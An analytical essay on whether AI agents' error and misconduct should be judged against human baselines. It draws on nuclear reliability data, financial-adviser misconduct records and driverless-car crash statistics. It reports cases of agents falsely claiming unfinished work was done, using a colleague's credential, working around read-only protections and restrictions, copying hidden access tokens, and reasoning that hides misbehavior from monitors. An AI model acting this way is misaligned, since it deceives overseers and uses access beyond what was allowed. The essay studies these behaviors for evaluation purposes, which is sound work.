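# Human error and misconduct rates as a standard for acceptable AI misbehavior

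## What it means to judge AI misbehavior by human rates

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks in other software, such as opening files, updating records, sending messages and, if it has access, moving money. Companies have begun to give agents work that employees used to do, and the agents sometimes make mistakes or break rules, as the employees did. One proposal is to accept errors and misconduct from an agent at the same rate as from the people who did the job before.

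Take a payments clerk. She checks invoices against purchase orders, pays the ones that match, and asks a manager to approve anything above a certain limit. Her employer then hands the work to an AI agent with the same access to the bank account and the same limit. Nearly all of the agent's payments are in order, but once in a while it pays a large invoice without asking anyone. Clerks have been known to do that too. Whether the employer should put up with it depends, under the proposal, on two rates:

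> A misbehavior of type M is tolerable in role R if the AI's rate of M is at or below the human rate of M in R.

*Misbehavior* here means any action that breaks a rule, an instruction or a reasonable expectation of honest work. In the example, M is paying above the limit without approval and R is the job of payments clerk. A rate is a number of incidents divided by the *exposure*, which is the number of actions, tasks, hours or worker-years in which the misbehavior could have occurred (a worker-year is the work one full-time employee does in a year). The human rate is the *human baseline*: the rate of that misbehavior among people doing the same work under stated conditions. So the test is

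incidents (AI) ÷ exposure (AI) ≤ incidents (people) ÷ exposure (people).

The question has become practical because agents now have the same access as staff. Nolan (2026), in *Advanced AI models are showing signs of laziness*, reports that companies are told agents can do much of their employees' work overnight, with nobody watching. Agents need accounts and permissions to do that work, which is why Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026), in *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, want government agencies to treat AI models as insider risks. *The Vulnerability With No CVE* (2026) describes three developers who let coding agents run commands without approving each one, on machines that also held credentials for production databases. Two of the agents deleted production tables. The tables were temporary and the developers meant to rebuild them, so nobody lost anything, but no check would have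 distinguished a temporary table from a critical one before the command ran.

Developers have also started to measure how often their models misbehave. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, gives rates of misaligned behavior over 54,218 replayed tasks from OpenAI staff's use of the company's coding agent. Once such rates exist, somebody will ask how they compare with human rates. Employees seem to compare agents with people unprompted. Participants in *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'* (2026) judged an agent's conduct by human standards, while wondering whether those standards fit.

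### What the proposal leaves open

The proposal is too vague to apply until we decide which people to compare AI with, what unit to use for the rate, whether the rate covers all misbehavior or only what was detected, and whether severity counts.

"The human rate" could be the rate of the clerk who left, of the average clerk in the industry, or of a careful clerk whose payments a second person countersigns. These rates will differ, probably by a lot, and working conditions may matter as much as the person. An AI's rate also depends on its working conditions. OpenAI tested its models in simulated offices, on tasks with ambiguous instructions and confusing permissions that its staff designed to produce mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, had an unauthorized-transaction rate of 38.0% without a written policy on when to stop and ask the user, and 7.4% with one. For GPT-6 Astra, the rates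 were 6.8% and 4.3%. The rate with the policy is presumably the one to use, since users get the policy by default, but then the clerks in the comparison should also have had a clear written policy.

The unit matters because an AI agent that makes far more payments than a human clerk can have a lower rate of misbehavior per payment and still misbehave more times per year.

Comparisons also depend on whether a rate is the *detected rate*, which covers misbehavior that came to light, or the *true rate*, which covers all that happened. A clerk's unauthorized payment enters the figures only if an auditor, a supplier or a colleague notices it. Researchers can keep a very complete log of an AI agent's actions. *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (Sadon, Gruenbaum and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on 41 office tasks in simulated companies, with a gateway between the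 agent and the business systems that blocked and recorded every attempted change. The benchmark graded what the agent tried to do, so a reply to a customer that quoted a confidential score counted as a disclosure even though no customer saw it. Few employers record their clerks' actions this completely. Comparing a nearly complete count for the AI with a detected rate for people therefore makes the AI look worse, relative to people, than it is.

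The count of AI misbehavior can also miss cases. OpenAI's monitor classified misbehavior by reading the model's written reasoning, and the company reports that Astra's reasoning reveals less about its misbehavior than earlier models' reasoning did about theirs.

The misbehavior rate depends most on which severity levels are counted. The monitor flagged Astra's behavior at severity 3 or above in 0.063% of the 54,218 tasks. OpenAI defines severity 3 as misaligned behavior that a reasonable user would probably not anticipate and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. The monitor flagged behavior at severity 1 or 2, such as overstated confidence, in 13.62% of tasks, more than 200 times as often. A human baseline is useful here only if it separates serious from minor misbehavior at the same threshold.

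One could also fold severity into the measure. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measure how often an agent violates a constraint and how bad the violations are, and then multiply:

risk = P(violation) × E[severity | violation],

where a violation of low severity weighs 0.25, a medium one 0.5 and a high one 1. Suppose the agent makes eight unauthorized payments in every thousand, all of low severity, and the clerks make two, all of high severity. Both come out at 0.002. On a bare count the agent is four times as bad as the clerks, and on this measure they tie. Rabanser and colleagues are themselves wary of averages here. They keep safety out of their overall reliability score, because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does something catastrophic in the remaining 1% can still have a good average.

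### Error and misconduct

Misbehavior includes both error and misconduct, which employers treat very differently. An *error* is a failure to do what one was trying to do, without knowingly breaking a rule, as when a clerk types 5,100 instead of 1,500. *Misconduct* is knowingly breaking a rule or duty, such as through fraud, falsified work or unauthorized access. It would include a clerk splitting an invoice in two so that each half stays under the approval limit.

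"Knowingly" is hard to define for an AI system, but we can give it a workable meaning based only on what the system did and recorded, without assuming anything like human intention. *The Agent Knew* (Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram, 2026) does this with pairs of tasks that are identical except for one fact, such as a ticket's status, which determines whether an action is allowed. It calls a violation "informed" if the agent had already read that fact when it acted. Four models violated the rule in 2% to 13% of episodes after reading the deciding fact.

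Two kinds of case put this test under some strain.

The first is an agent that reports an unfinished task as finished. The computer scientist Stuart Russell told Nolan about a user who gave Claude Code, the coding agent of the AI company Anthropic, 80 files to go through and fix. It submitted a full report saying that all 80 were done, but it had opened only 11. Skipping 69 files might be an error, since anyone can lose track in a long job. The false claim is harder to excuse, but whether it was misconduct depends on what information the agent had when it wrote the report. It was misconduct if the agent's record showed 11 files opened, but an error if the agent was working from a faulty summary of its earlier steps.

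The record often shows whether a false claim was informed. In the typical false claim that Sadon and colleagues found, the gateway rejects a change and reports that nothing was changed, but the agent then tells the customer or a colleague that the change went through. The agent had received the refusal, so its claim was informed. False claims of all kinds were the most common violation, occurring in 290 of the 2,304 runs that produced an answer, but that count includes false statements about the contents of company records, some of which may be misreadings. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a starker case from the company's internal traffic, in which the model edited a research draft to state that an equation had been computed and verified, although it knew this was false.

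Writers on such cases tend to hedge about intention. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025), which compares agents with human workers on the same jobs, describes agents that fabricate results to "pretend" they finished, for instance when they struggle to extract figures from scanned bills. The essay *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes systems that stop early, claim to be done and seem to "try" to make sloppy work look good. Both put the verb that implies intention in quotation marks. This hedge doesn't affect whether a case counts as error or misconduct, because that depends on what the agent had read and what it then did.

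The second hard case is an agent that uses a credential it found but was not given. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (Lim and Neo, 2026) tested this by cutting 100 real coding sessions partway through and having another model simulate the user and the computer from there on. The agent had to upload its changes and propose them for the shared code. Its own credential failed, but a valid one belonging to a named colleague was in a nearby file. The three models tested used the colleague's credential in 1 to 6 runs out of 100. One of them did so after writing that switching accounts might be risky.

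(These figures also show why exposure needs care. In some runs the agent never issued a command that would have turned up the credential. The number of real opportunities was therefore below 100, and the rate per opportunity was higher than 1 to 6%.)

Lim and Neo call this behavior overeagerness, meaning that the agent goes beyond what a reasonable user would expect while still pursuing the user's goal. They separate it from sabotage, where a system works toward some other goal. But a helpful purpose does not turn misconduct into error. A clerk who logs in with a colleague's password to get payments out on time is pursuing her employer's goal, and most employers would still discipline her.

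Using someone else's account could be an error rather than misconduct if the model did it out of ignorance, but the evidence on this is less clear. Lim and Neo could not tell whether the models understood that the account belonged to someone else. In one of the cases that OpenAI logged, a user asked GPT-5.6 Sol to keep a data pipeline running. A job could not read its files, so the model searched hidden stores of credentials, copied access tokens to another machine and restarted the job. The user had not authorized this, but does not seem to have forbidden it either. Employees hardly need to be told not to use other people's access, but it is less clear what an agent should be expected to know without being told.

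One way to tell error from misconduct is to state the rule and see what changes. Lim and Neo did this in a related test, where the agent had to edit a file that the system had marked read-only. With no explicit rule, the three models got around the protection in 87 to 94 runs out of 100. When a line in the project's instructions forbade it, two of the models stopped entirely, while the third, Kimi K3, still did it in 13 runs. Many of the violations without the rule therefore look like error, with the agent mistaking a restriction for a fault to repair. One exception was a run in which GPT-5.6 Terra found that someone had locked the file with a special flag, and cleared the flag. Kimi K3's 13 runs look much more like misconduct. In one, the model called the rule "a hard constraint" and then worked around it.

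The test for "knowingly" has to be the same for people and AI. Employers usually record misconduct only after someone has looked into what the employee knew. If the AI figure includes every informed violation but the human figure includes only proven cases, the human baseline will be too low. Sometimes the record also has too little evidence to apply any test. OpenAI concedes that honest mistakes can be hard to distinguish from strategically misaligned behavior from actions alone. When the record shows only actions, it is probably better to compare all misbehavior, knowing or not, than to guess which violations were knowing.

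### Three uses of a human rate

People who bring up human rates in this connection can mean quite different things by it. Suppose that clerks make 5 unauthorized payments in every 10,000, that the agent makes 4, and that a known fix would bring the agent down to 1. (The numbers are invented.)

The most modest use of the clerks' figure is as context. A rate of four in 10,000 means little to someone who has never run an accounts department, but it means more next to the clerks' five in 10,000. This comparison alone doesn't settle what the employer should do. Many published figures would be easier to interpret with similar context. Astra's 4.3% for unauthorized transactions comes from tests that OpenAI deliberately made difficult, and it is hard to interpret without knowing how office workers would do on the same tests.

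An employer can go further and make the human rate a minimum standard for deployment, so that the agent stays in trial until it makes no more than 5 unauthorized payments in 10,000. Rabanser and colleagues similarly suggest that an organization could require minimum levels of consistency and safety before an agent moves from a pilot to real work, much as aircraft systems need certification before they enter service. They leave those levels to the organization, which could base them on human rates. Anthropic likewise wants developers to measure how agents fail before giving them more authority.

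The third use treats the human rate as a level at which no further improvement is required. The agent is at 4 and the clerks were at 5, so the employer may skip the fix. This is a much stronger claim than the minimum standard, though the two are easy to confuse because both involve the same number. Under the minimum standard, the employer deploys the agent only if it does at least as well as people, and may still have to improve it afterwards. Rabanser and colleagues warn that people could use reliability tests to justify premature deployment if they treat a pass as sufficient when it is only necessary.

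The phrase "tolerable if" places the proposal in the third use, which is where most of the disagreement lies. Few people object to reporting the human rate beside the AI's, and even someone who wants far stricter limits for AI can accept the human rate as a bare minimum. They disagree about whether an employer whose agent has a rate of 4 is still obliged to make the fix.

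## How often people err and break rules at work

Most employers don't record how often people err or break rules, or how many opportunities they had to do so, in a form that outsiders can use. The better figures come from a few places where people had a strong reason to keep count, such as nuclear control rooms, the compliance departments of very large companies, and the US financial advice industry, where advisers must disclose complaints and penalties against them.

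### Errors

The best-known numbers for human error first came from the assembly of nuclear weapons. In 1962 Alan Swain presented the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP). He and his colleagues spent the rest of the decade collecting data on human performance, mostly to make weapons assembly more reliable, according to Boring's *Fifty Years of THERP and Human Reliability Analysis* (2012). Swain and Guttmann then set out a version for power plants in *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications* (1980), which was finalized in 1983.

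An analyst who uses THERP splits a procedure into small steps, such as reading a gauge or closing a valve, and assigns each step a *human error probability*, the chance that an operator gets it wrong on one attempt. If that probability is 1 in 1,000, an operator who performs the step four times on each of 250 working days a year will make one error a year on average. Boring gives a usual range of 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 for skilled actions, before any adjustment for conditions. The full scale runs from 1 in 100,000 to certain failure.

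The adjustment can matter more than the starting value. Kelly and Boring (2009), in *Human Reliability Analysis (HRA)*, a course for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), teach a simplified descendant of THERP called SPAR-H. Analysts start from 1 in 100 for diagnosing a problem and 1 in 1,000 for carrying out an action, then multiply by a factor for each of eight conditions. For an action, high stress doubles the probability of failure, poor training triples it, and incomplete written procedures multiply it by 20. Having five times as much time as the action needs divides it by 10. When three or more conditions are unfavorable, analysts replace the plain product, which could exceed 1, with

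probability = N × C ÷ (N × (C − 1) + 1),

where N is the starting value and C is the product of the factors.

SPAR-H is a method for control rooms, so applying it to the action of keying in a payment is only an illustration. A stressed, poorly trained clerk with incomplete instructions has C = 2 × 3 × 20 = 120, which gives an error probability of 0.107, or about one error in nine payments. An experienced clerk with plenty of time, good software and a well-run office has C = 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.0125, which gives one in 80,000. Both calculations start from the same nominal rate, and the results differ more than 8,000-fold. Neither figure is reliable, but an error rate for "payments clerks" means little without a description of the clerks and their working conditions.

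A second signature also catches fewer errors than it would if the two signers worked independently, because people on the same team tend to share their mistakes. Suppose a clerk enters a wrong amount 1 time in 1,000, and a countersigner working independently would miss it 1 time in 100. Errors should then get past both people 1 time in 100,000. Kelly and Boring have analysts raise the countersigner's probability of a miss, p, to (1 + p) ÷ 2 when the two belong to the same crew and act close together in time but in different places. That is slightly over a half, so errors get through about 1 time in 2,000. For a checker from another crew at a later time, the formula is (1 + 19p) ÷ 20, and errors get through about 1 time in 17,000.

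All of these are planning values more than measurements. Serious incidents at nuclear plants are rare, so analysts have often had to use expert judgment where data were missing, as Boring acknowledges. A later NRC compilation of human error data still includes expert judgment, alongside simulator records, operating experience and laboratory experiments.

Figures from the field describe real work, but they tend to include only the errors that somebody pursued. For example, *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (Egan, Matvos and Seru, 2016) cites an annual medical malpractice incidence of roughly 1% among physicians. A physician makes many decisions in a year, most wrong ones probably do no lasting harm, and not every harmed patient complains. The 1% is therefore a rate of contested, harmful error per physician-year. Comparing it with an error probability per action requires knowing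 how many actions a physician takes in a year and what share of errors lead to a claim.

People also quote human error as a share of accidents. Kelly and Boring reproduce estimates of 90% for accidents at sea, 60 to 87% for the airline industry and 65% for commercial nuclear power. These shares don't measure how often people err. If engines became more reliable while crews erred as often as before, the human share of accidents would rise.

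### Misconduct in a register and in a case collection

Egan and colleagues' study of US financial advisers is probably the most complete count of misconduct in any profession. It uses the public database in which the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the industry's self-regulatory body, keeps every adviser's employment history and disclosures. The data cover 1.2 million advisers and about 8 million adviser-years from 2005 to 2015. FINRA sorts disclosures into 23 categories, many of which, such as personal bankruptcy, need not involve wrongdoing. Egan and colleagues counted six as misconduct, including regulatory penalties, criminal cases that ended against the adviser, dismissals after allegations, and customer disputes that ended in a settlement or an award.

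In a given year, 0.60% of advisers received at least one such disclosure, and 7.28% had received one at some point in their careers. The median settlement was $40,000, which suggests that most of these cases were more serious than clerical errors.

The 0.60% is a rate per person, so an adviser with several disclosures in one year counts once. It also includes advisers who never deal with clients and so have little opportunity to mistreat them. For both reasons, it understates the rate of incidents among advisers who do see clients. However, some firms may settle disputes they could have won, which would make the figure too high.

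The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body for fraud investigators, publishes what is probably the best-known collection of workplace fraud cases. The newest edition, *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), covers 2,402 cases from 143 countries and territories, with losses of more than $3.4 billion. The collection can't be used to work out how often people commit fraud.

In an online survey between July and September 2025, ACFE asked examiners to describe the largest fraud they had investigated since January 2024. It received 10,276 responses, of which 2,402 were usable. About 59% of respondents had investigated more than five frauds in the previous two years, and 29% more than 20, but each could describe only one. The number of cases therefore reflects how many examiners answered, and the 25% rise from 1,921 cases in the previous edition is not evidence that fraud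 became more common. The cases also cannot be used to calculate a fraud rate, because the survey did not cover the honest employees of the victim organizations or the organizations that had no fraud.

The figure often quoted with the report, that organizations lose 5% of revenue to fraud each year, is the examiners' own estimate and can't be converted into a number of incidents.

The collection is much better evidence on what happens within known cases. The typical fraud lasted 12 months before anyone detected it, and 43% came to light through tips. Employers referred 54% of cases to law enforcement, and 72% of those referrals ended in a conviction or a plea of guilty or no contest, so about four in ten of the frauds that employers had found and investigated led to a conviction. Among organizations that did not refer a case, 35% gave fear of bad publicity as a reason. A count of convictions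 would therefore miss most of the fraud that employers know about, in addition to undetected fraud.

### Three ways to count

FINRA's disclosures and ACFE's cases cover only what somebody detected and, usually, investigated. The example of the payments clerk who might pay an invoice above her limit without approval shows what alternatives to counting detected cases would involve.

Her employer could ask all clerks, anonymously, whether they had done this in the past year. Their answers can reveal violations that nobody else noticed, although some clerks will deny it and others will have forgotten. The method hardly works for errors, because a clerk who typed 5,100 instead of 1,500 and never found out has nothing to report. A yes-or-no question also measures only the share of clerks who did it at least once, not the rate per payment.

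The employer could also actively look for violations. An auditor can draw payments at random and check each one for an approval, or plant invented invoices above the limit and count how many the clerks pay without asking. With either method, the auditor knows how many opportunities there were to break the rule, because the number of payments checked or invoices planted is known. But an audit finds only violations that leave a trace in the documents, and a planted test covers only the temptations its designer thought of. Clerks who suspect a test will presumably also follow the rules more carefully than usual.

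These methods can give very different answers, and even two counts of detected cases can differ widely. Soltes (2019), in *The frequency of corporate misconduct*, compared what large firms know about their own misconduct with what the public can see. According to Corporate Crime Reporter's *Study Finds Major Corporations Engage in Wrongdoing Twice A Week*, which quotes the study at length, he obtained the internal records of three Fortune 500 companies with an average of about 96,000 employees. In 2017 the firms substantiated an average of 128 cases each, including 18 of bribery and 16 of financial fraud. The other 94 involved misconduct such as environmental violations and abuses of workers' rights. Violation Tracker, the broadest public database he used, had an average of two cases per firm, and the records of the Department of Justice, the Securities and Exchange Commission and securities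 fraud lawsuits had none.

The internal count is 64 times the highest public count. It equals about 1.3 cases per 1,000 employees a year, compared with one per 48,000 employees in the public database.

Three firms are a small sample, and these had volunteered their figures for a benchmarking exercise, so Soltes checked them against data from NAVEX, which runs misconduct-reporting hotlines at 5,779 firms. Those firms received 1.4 reports per 100 employees, which would mean 1,344 a year at a firm of 96,000. About 18.5% of reports concerned the kind of corporate misconduct he was counting, and investigators substantiated half of those. That gives 124 cases a year, close to the 128. The match may be partly luck, because the hotline figure leaves out cases that employees took straight to a manager, but it suggests that the three firms were not highly unusual.

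The study also compares one internal case every three days at three very large firms with one public violation every 1,586 days at the average company. Part of this gap of more than 500-fold may come from the difference in firm size. The 64-fold gap is the safer figure because both counts cover the same firms in the same year.

Even a firm's internal count includes only the misconduct it detects. A firm whose staff trust the hotline will record more misconduct than one whose staff are afraid to use it, though the first firm may well have less. The US government does not measure corporate crime rates, so *Corporate Crime and Punishment*, an article in the *Texas Law Review*, uses proxies such as whistleblower complaints and reports of suspicious financial activity.

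### Correcting for what nobody sees

If p is the probability that a violation comes to light, then

true rate = detected rate ÷ p.

If an employer finds a quarter of all misconduct cases, and it finds one case per 100 worker-years, the true rate is four cases per 100 worker-years.

The true rate is the detected rate divided by p, the share of cases that come to light, but p is hard to estimate. If an employer detects one case per 100 worker-years, the true rate is one per 50 if half of cases come to light and one per 10 if a tenth do. An employer who knows p only to within a factor of five can't know the true rate more precisely than that, however good its case files are. ACFE acknowledges that fraud may never be fully measurable because people conceal it.

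There are ways to narrow p down. If we assume that every public case at Soltes's three firms was also in their internal files, then at most 2 in 128 of their violations, or 1.6%, reached the public database. The real figure must be lower, because the firms won't have caught everything themselves. An employer can also measure its own controls by planting violations. If an auditor slips 40 improper payments into the ledger and the usual review finds 10, then p is about a quarter. (This is too optimistic if real offenders cover their tracks better than the auditor does.)

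Using a single detection rate p for all misbehavior can mislead. Suppose an employer finds one large theft and one padded expense claim, and that half of large thefts are detected but only one in 20 padded claims. The true numbers are 2 large thefts and 20 padded claims, so large thefts make up half of the detected cases but only one in 11 of the actual cases. The correction therefore has to treat each level of severity separately, or the baseline will make human misconduct look both rarer and more serious than it is.

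Delays in detection also affect the comparison between people and AI agents. If a typical fraud runs for a year before anyone detects it, a record of clerks' conduct last quarter will show fewer violations now than it will in two years, whereas an AI agent's violations may appear in the logs the same day.

Now compare the clerks with an agent. Let q be the probability that the employer's logs and monitors catch a violation by the agent. What the employer sees is

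measured ratio = (q ÷ p) × true ratio,

where each ratio is the AI's rate divided by the human rate. Suppose the employer discovers 5 unauthorized payments in every 10,000 that clerks make, which is a quarter of the actual number. The agent makes 10 in every 10,000, and the logs catch them all. (These numbers are invented.) Here q ÷ p is 4. The agent looks twice as bad as the clerks, but the clerks' true rate is 20, so the agent is in fact half as bad. An employer who applied the "at or below the human rate" test to the raw figures would turn down an agent that was an improvement.

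The bias runs against the AI whenever q is larger than p, and in its favor whenever q is smaller.

The second possibility is plausible because monitors like OpenAI's can miss violations. If monitoring caught only one in ten of the agent's unauthorized payments, q ÷ p would be 0.4, and the agent would look better than it is.

Correcting the human rate for undetected violations also raises the allowance for the AI, most of all where employers watch their staff least. A company that guesses it detects one violation in 20 can turn five detected cases per 10,000 payments into an allowance of 100. Where possible, it is probably better to avoid the guess by putting a sample of the agent's payments through the same review as the clerks' payments, without the extra logs, and comparing the rates of detected violations. This works only if the review is about equally good at detecting violations by the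 agent and by the clerks, but that is a weaker assumption than a specific detection rate.

### How unevenly misconduct is spread

An average rate would be easier to use if everyone were close to it. Among financial advisers, they aren't. Egan and colleagues worked out what repeat offending would look like if misconduct struck at random. Their data follow advisers for an average of 3.6 years after a first disclosure, so at 0.60% a year the share with a second one should be

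1 − (1 − 0.006)^3.6 ≈ 2%.

Among currently registered advisers with a record, the actual share was 27%. In the year after a disclosure, an adviser had an 11% chance of another. The chance fell to roughly 4% by the fifth year and 1.5% by the ninth, which was still more than double the average.

Some of this could reflect the firms these advisers work for, so Egan and colleagues also compared advisers at the same firm in the same county and year. A prior record still added 2.4 percentage points to the annual probability of misconduct, which makes past offenders about five times as likely to offend as the average adviser. Almost 8% of registered advisers have a record. If they offend at a rate of 3% a year, the rest must offend at roughly 0.4% to produce the 0.60% average.

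Patterns differ in other professions. Malpractice eventually involves more than half of US physicians, so it is much less concentrated among a few repeat offenders. For fraud in general, it is harder to tell how much repeat offenders matter. ASIS International's *Fraud Prevention Background Checks* (2026) cites ACFE's finding that 88% of fraudsters passed their pre-employment checks without a red flag, and that 4% of cases involved someone with an earlier fraud conviction. How strongly a conviction predicts fraud depends on what share of all employees have one. If 1% do, they commit fraud at about four times the rate of other employees.

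Misconduct rates also vary widely among firms. Egan and colleagues found that, among firms with at least 100 advisers, 5% of advisers at the median firm had misconduct records, and the share was above 10% in the top quarter of firms. In 2015, almost one in five advisers at Oppenheimer & Co. had a record, compared with about one in 36 at USAA Financial Advisors. New misconduct was 37% more common at firms where an owner or executive had a record.

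The job market helps these differences persist. In the year after a misconduct disclosure, 48% of advisers leave their firm, compared with 19% of other advisers. But 44% of those who leave after a disclosure find another job in the industry within a year, and they tend to join firms that already employ more advisers with misconduct records.

Incentives and opportunity probably explain part of the pattern. Adviser misconduct is more common at firms that serve retail investors, and in counties with older, wealthier and less educated populations. Egan and colleagues suggest that some firms specialize in customers who are unlikely to look up an adviser's record, though they don't consider the evidence conclusive. In more than half of ACFE's cases, fraud occurred because controls were missing or someone overrode them.

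Rates of error and misconduct vary among people in the same role, so the verdict on an AI can depend on which of them it is compared with. An AI adviser with a misconduct rate of 0.5% a year would do better than the average for the profession but worse than the advisers with clean records, who are more than 90% of it. The statistics don't show whether the average or the careful worker should set the standard.

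### Which roles have a baseline

US financial advisers come closest to having a usable baseline for misconduct, because the exposure is known, the definition is public and the data cover a decade. Calculating a true rate still requires an estimate of p. Nuclear plant operators have the most developed figures for error, but those figures apply to control-room steps and rest partly on judgment. Only order-of-magnitude figures are available for physicians (about 1% a year for malpractice) and public employees (under 0.01% a year for corruption), and Egan and colleagues take both from earlier work. Soltes's figure of 1.3 cases per 1,000 employees is useful for a very large company as a whole, but it is not a baseline for any one job because it pools everyone from the warehouse to the finance department.

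There is no comparable figure for payments clerks. Billing schemes appear in 21% of ACFE's cases, and 13% of cases came from accounting departments, but there is no count of the clerks who handled their invoices honestly. The same is largely true of programmers, customer-service staff and others whose work needs no license and leaves no public disciplinary record. An employer who wants a baseline for such a role will usually have to produce it by auditing a sample of the staff's work. This is best done before the agent takes over, while people are still doing the job.

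## The argument that AI need only do better than the person it replaces

The main argument for judging AI by human rates is that people do harm at work too, so an employer who turns down an imperfect AI keeps an imperfect person. For the payments clerk and the agent that might take over her job, it has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Either the clerk or the agent will pay the invoices.
2. The agent does less harm per invoice than the clerk.
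3. Nothing else of importance changes when the agent takes over.
4. So using the agent is an improvement, and nobody should stop the employer from using it.

If the premises hold, refusing the agent causes avoidable harm. Suppose again that clerks make 5 unauthorized payments in every 10,000 and the agent makes 4. A company that pays a million invoices a year would have 100 more unauthorized payments a year if its manager kept the clerks while waiting for a perfect agent.

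### The price of waiting

In *The Enemy of Good*, Kalra and Groves (2017) of RAND, a US research organization, modeled road deaths under different rules for when automated cars may go on sale. One rule allows the cars once they are 10% safer than the average human driver, while the others require them to be 75% or 90% safer.

The model covered 500 scenarios, which varied how fast people buy self-driving cars, how fast those cars improve, how much people drive and how safe ordinary cars become. Introducing self-driving cars early saved more lives in the short term in most scenarios. In the long term, waiting never led to fewer deaths, and in the worst case it led to more than half a million additional deaths.

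RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two scenarios. In one, self-driving cars go on sale in 2020 at 10% safer than people, become about 90% safer by 2035, and save 1.1 million lives by 2070. In the other, regulators hold the cars back until 2040, when they are almost perfect. People then adopt them faster, but the cars save only 580,000 lives by 2070.

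Most of the 1.1 million comes from later improvement in the cars, and very little from their being 10% safer at the start. About 37,000 people died on US roads in 2016. Making every mile 10% safer would have saved about 3,700 of them, or 185,000 over 50 years at that rate, and automated cars would drive only a small share of the miles at first. Kalra and Groves assumed that cars improve faster when more of them are on the road. They also considered a case in which cars improve quickly without widespread use, so that waiting would lead to few additional deaths, but they thought it implausible.

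It looks less implausible now. Waymo, the robotaxi company that began as Google's self-driving car project, reports 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers over 271.3 million miles. Americans drive about 3.2 trillion miles a year, so one company got well past the 75% mark, at least for injuries, with less than a ten-thousandth of a year's US driving. Waymo did need public roads, so its record doesn't support a ban. But a small deployment may provide much of the learning that Kalra and Groves expected from a large one. An office agent can learn with even less risk, since an employer can run it on last year's invoices without making any payments.

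Kalra herself stopped short of saying that regulators should admit any car that beats the average driver. She thought that a backlash after one bad crash could halt the whole industry, and that the right threshold was probably somewhere between slightly better than average and nearly perfect. (RAND disclosed that her husband was president of a self-driving start-up, and stated that neither he nor his companies had influenced the work.)

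### Driverless cars and the average driver

Driverless cars are also the best test of the second premise, because they have done the same work as people in the same places for long enough to compare the two. Waymo's figures run to June 2026 and cover trips without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
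|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

The last row rests on about 3 crashes, where the benchmark predicts 58.

Waymo's researchers built the benchmark from police crash records and official mileage figures for the areas where its cars operate. They kept only passenger vehicles on the types of road that Waymo used, which excluded freeways. They gave more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo's cars drive most, since crash rates vary a lot within a city. They counted every crash regardless of fault.

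About 32% of injury crashes go unreported to the police, so the researchers also raised the human injury rate, in effect dividing the recorded rate by 0.68. Without this correction, the benchmark would fall from 3.77 to about 2.6, and Waymo would still have 74% fewer injury crashes. The researchers didn't correct the other two measures for underreporting, which probably makes human drivers look slightly better than they are.

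Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, accounted for unreported crashes by removing minor crashes from the driverless count, rather than adding crashes to the human count. They work for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers. They read the companies' accounts of 736 crashes and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police if the car had no expensive sensors or company name on its side. Only 22% met that test. After this adjustment, Waymo's driverless cars had 64 crashes in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas. Waymo's rate was 68% lower overall, but the difference was 76% in Phoenix and only 35% in San Francisco. The researchers could not calculate a rate for any other company because only Waymo publishes its full mileage.

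The main criticism of these comparisons is that the average driver is too easy to beat. The average includes people who are drunk, distracted or aggressive, and Teoh and colleagues point out that a crash rate below this average doesn't make a car "safe". In *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress*, the safety engineer Philip Koopman adds that the average includes people driving old cars without modern safety features.

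Waymo replies that it wants to measure its effect on the roads as they are. It adds that nobody can calculate a crash rate for sober, attentive drivers, because nobody knows how many miles they drive. It answers the point about old cars with a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles. Waymo's cars had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human-driven cars in general and 90% fewer than those from model years 2018 to 2021, so old cars explain very little of the difference.

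To match Waymo on injuries, careful drivers would need a crash rate 82% below the average. If, purely for illustration, impaired and distracted driving accounted for a tenth of all miles and half of all injury crashes, everyone else's rate would be 0.5 ÷ 0.9, or 56%, of the average. That is 2.1 injury crashes per million miles, more than three times Waymo's 0.67. A car that was only 10% better than average, like the one in RAND's early scenario, would crash about 60% more often than these careful drivers. So it makes little difference to the verdict on Waymo whether the standard is the careful driver or the average one, but that choice could easily decide the verdict on a system only slightly better than average.

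Koopman's other objection concerns deaths. Human drivers in the US have roughly one fatal crash per 100 million miles. A fleet with the same rate would have about a 5% chance (e⁻³) of driving 300 million miles without a fatal crash, so it takes about that many miles without one to show, at the usual level of confidence, that a fleet is no worse than people. When Waymo was giving 50,000 rides a week, Koopman estimated that it would need about 20 years to drive that far. Waymo has grown much faster than that, but it still publishes no separate comparison for deaths because it considers its mileage too low. The claim that refusing such cars leads to more deaths therefore depends on a plausible inference from injuries to deaths.

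### Which person sets the standard

Some rules compare AI with the overall human record. In 2017 an ethics commission set up by Germany's transport ministry proposed that the state should license automated driving only if it promised a "positive balance of risks", meaning less harm than human driving causes. The commission meant this as a minimum, since its goal was to prevent harm completely.

Reuters reportedly has a similar rule that an AI tool in its newsroom must have a lower average error rate than people. Editors can check this by giving both the same work and counting mistakes. But a plain average counts a misspelled street name and a wrong interest rate equally, and the result depends on whether the tool is compared with senior editors or new recruits on a night shift.

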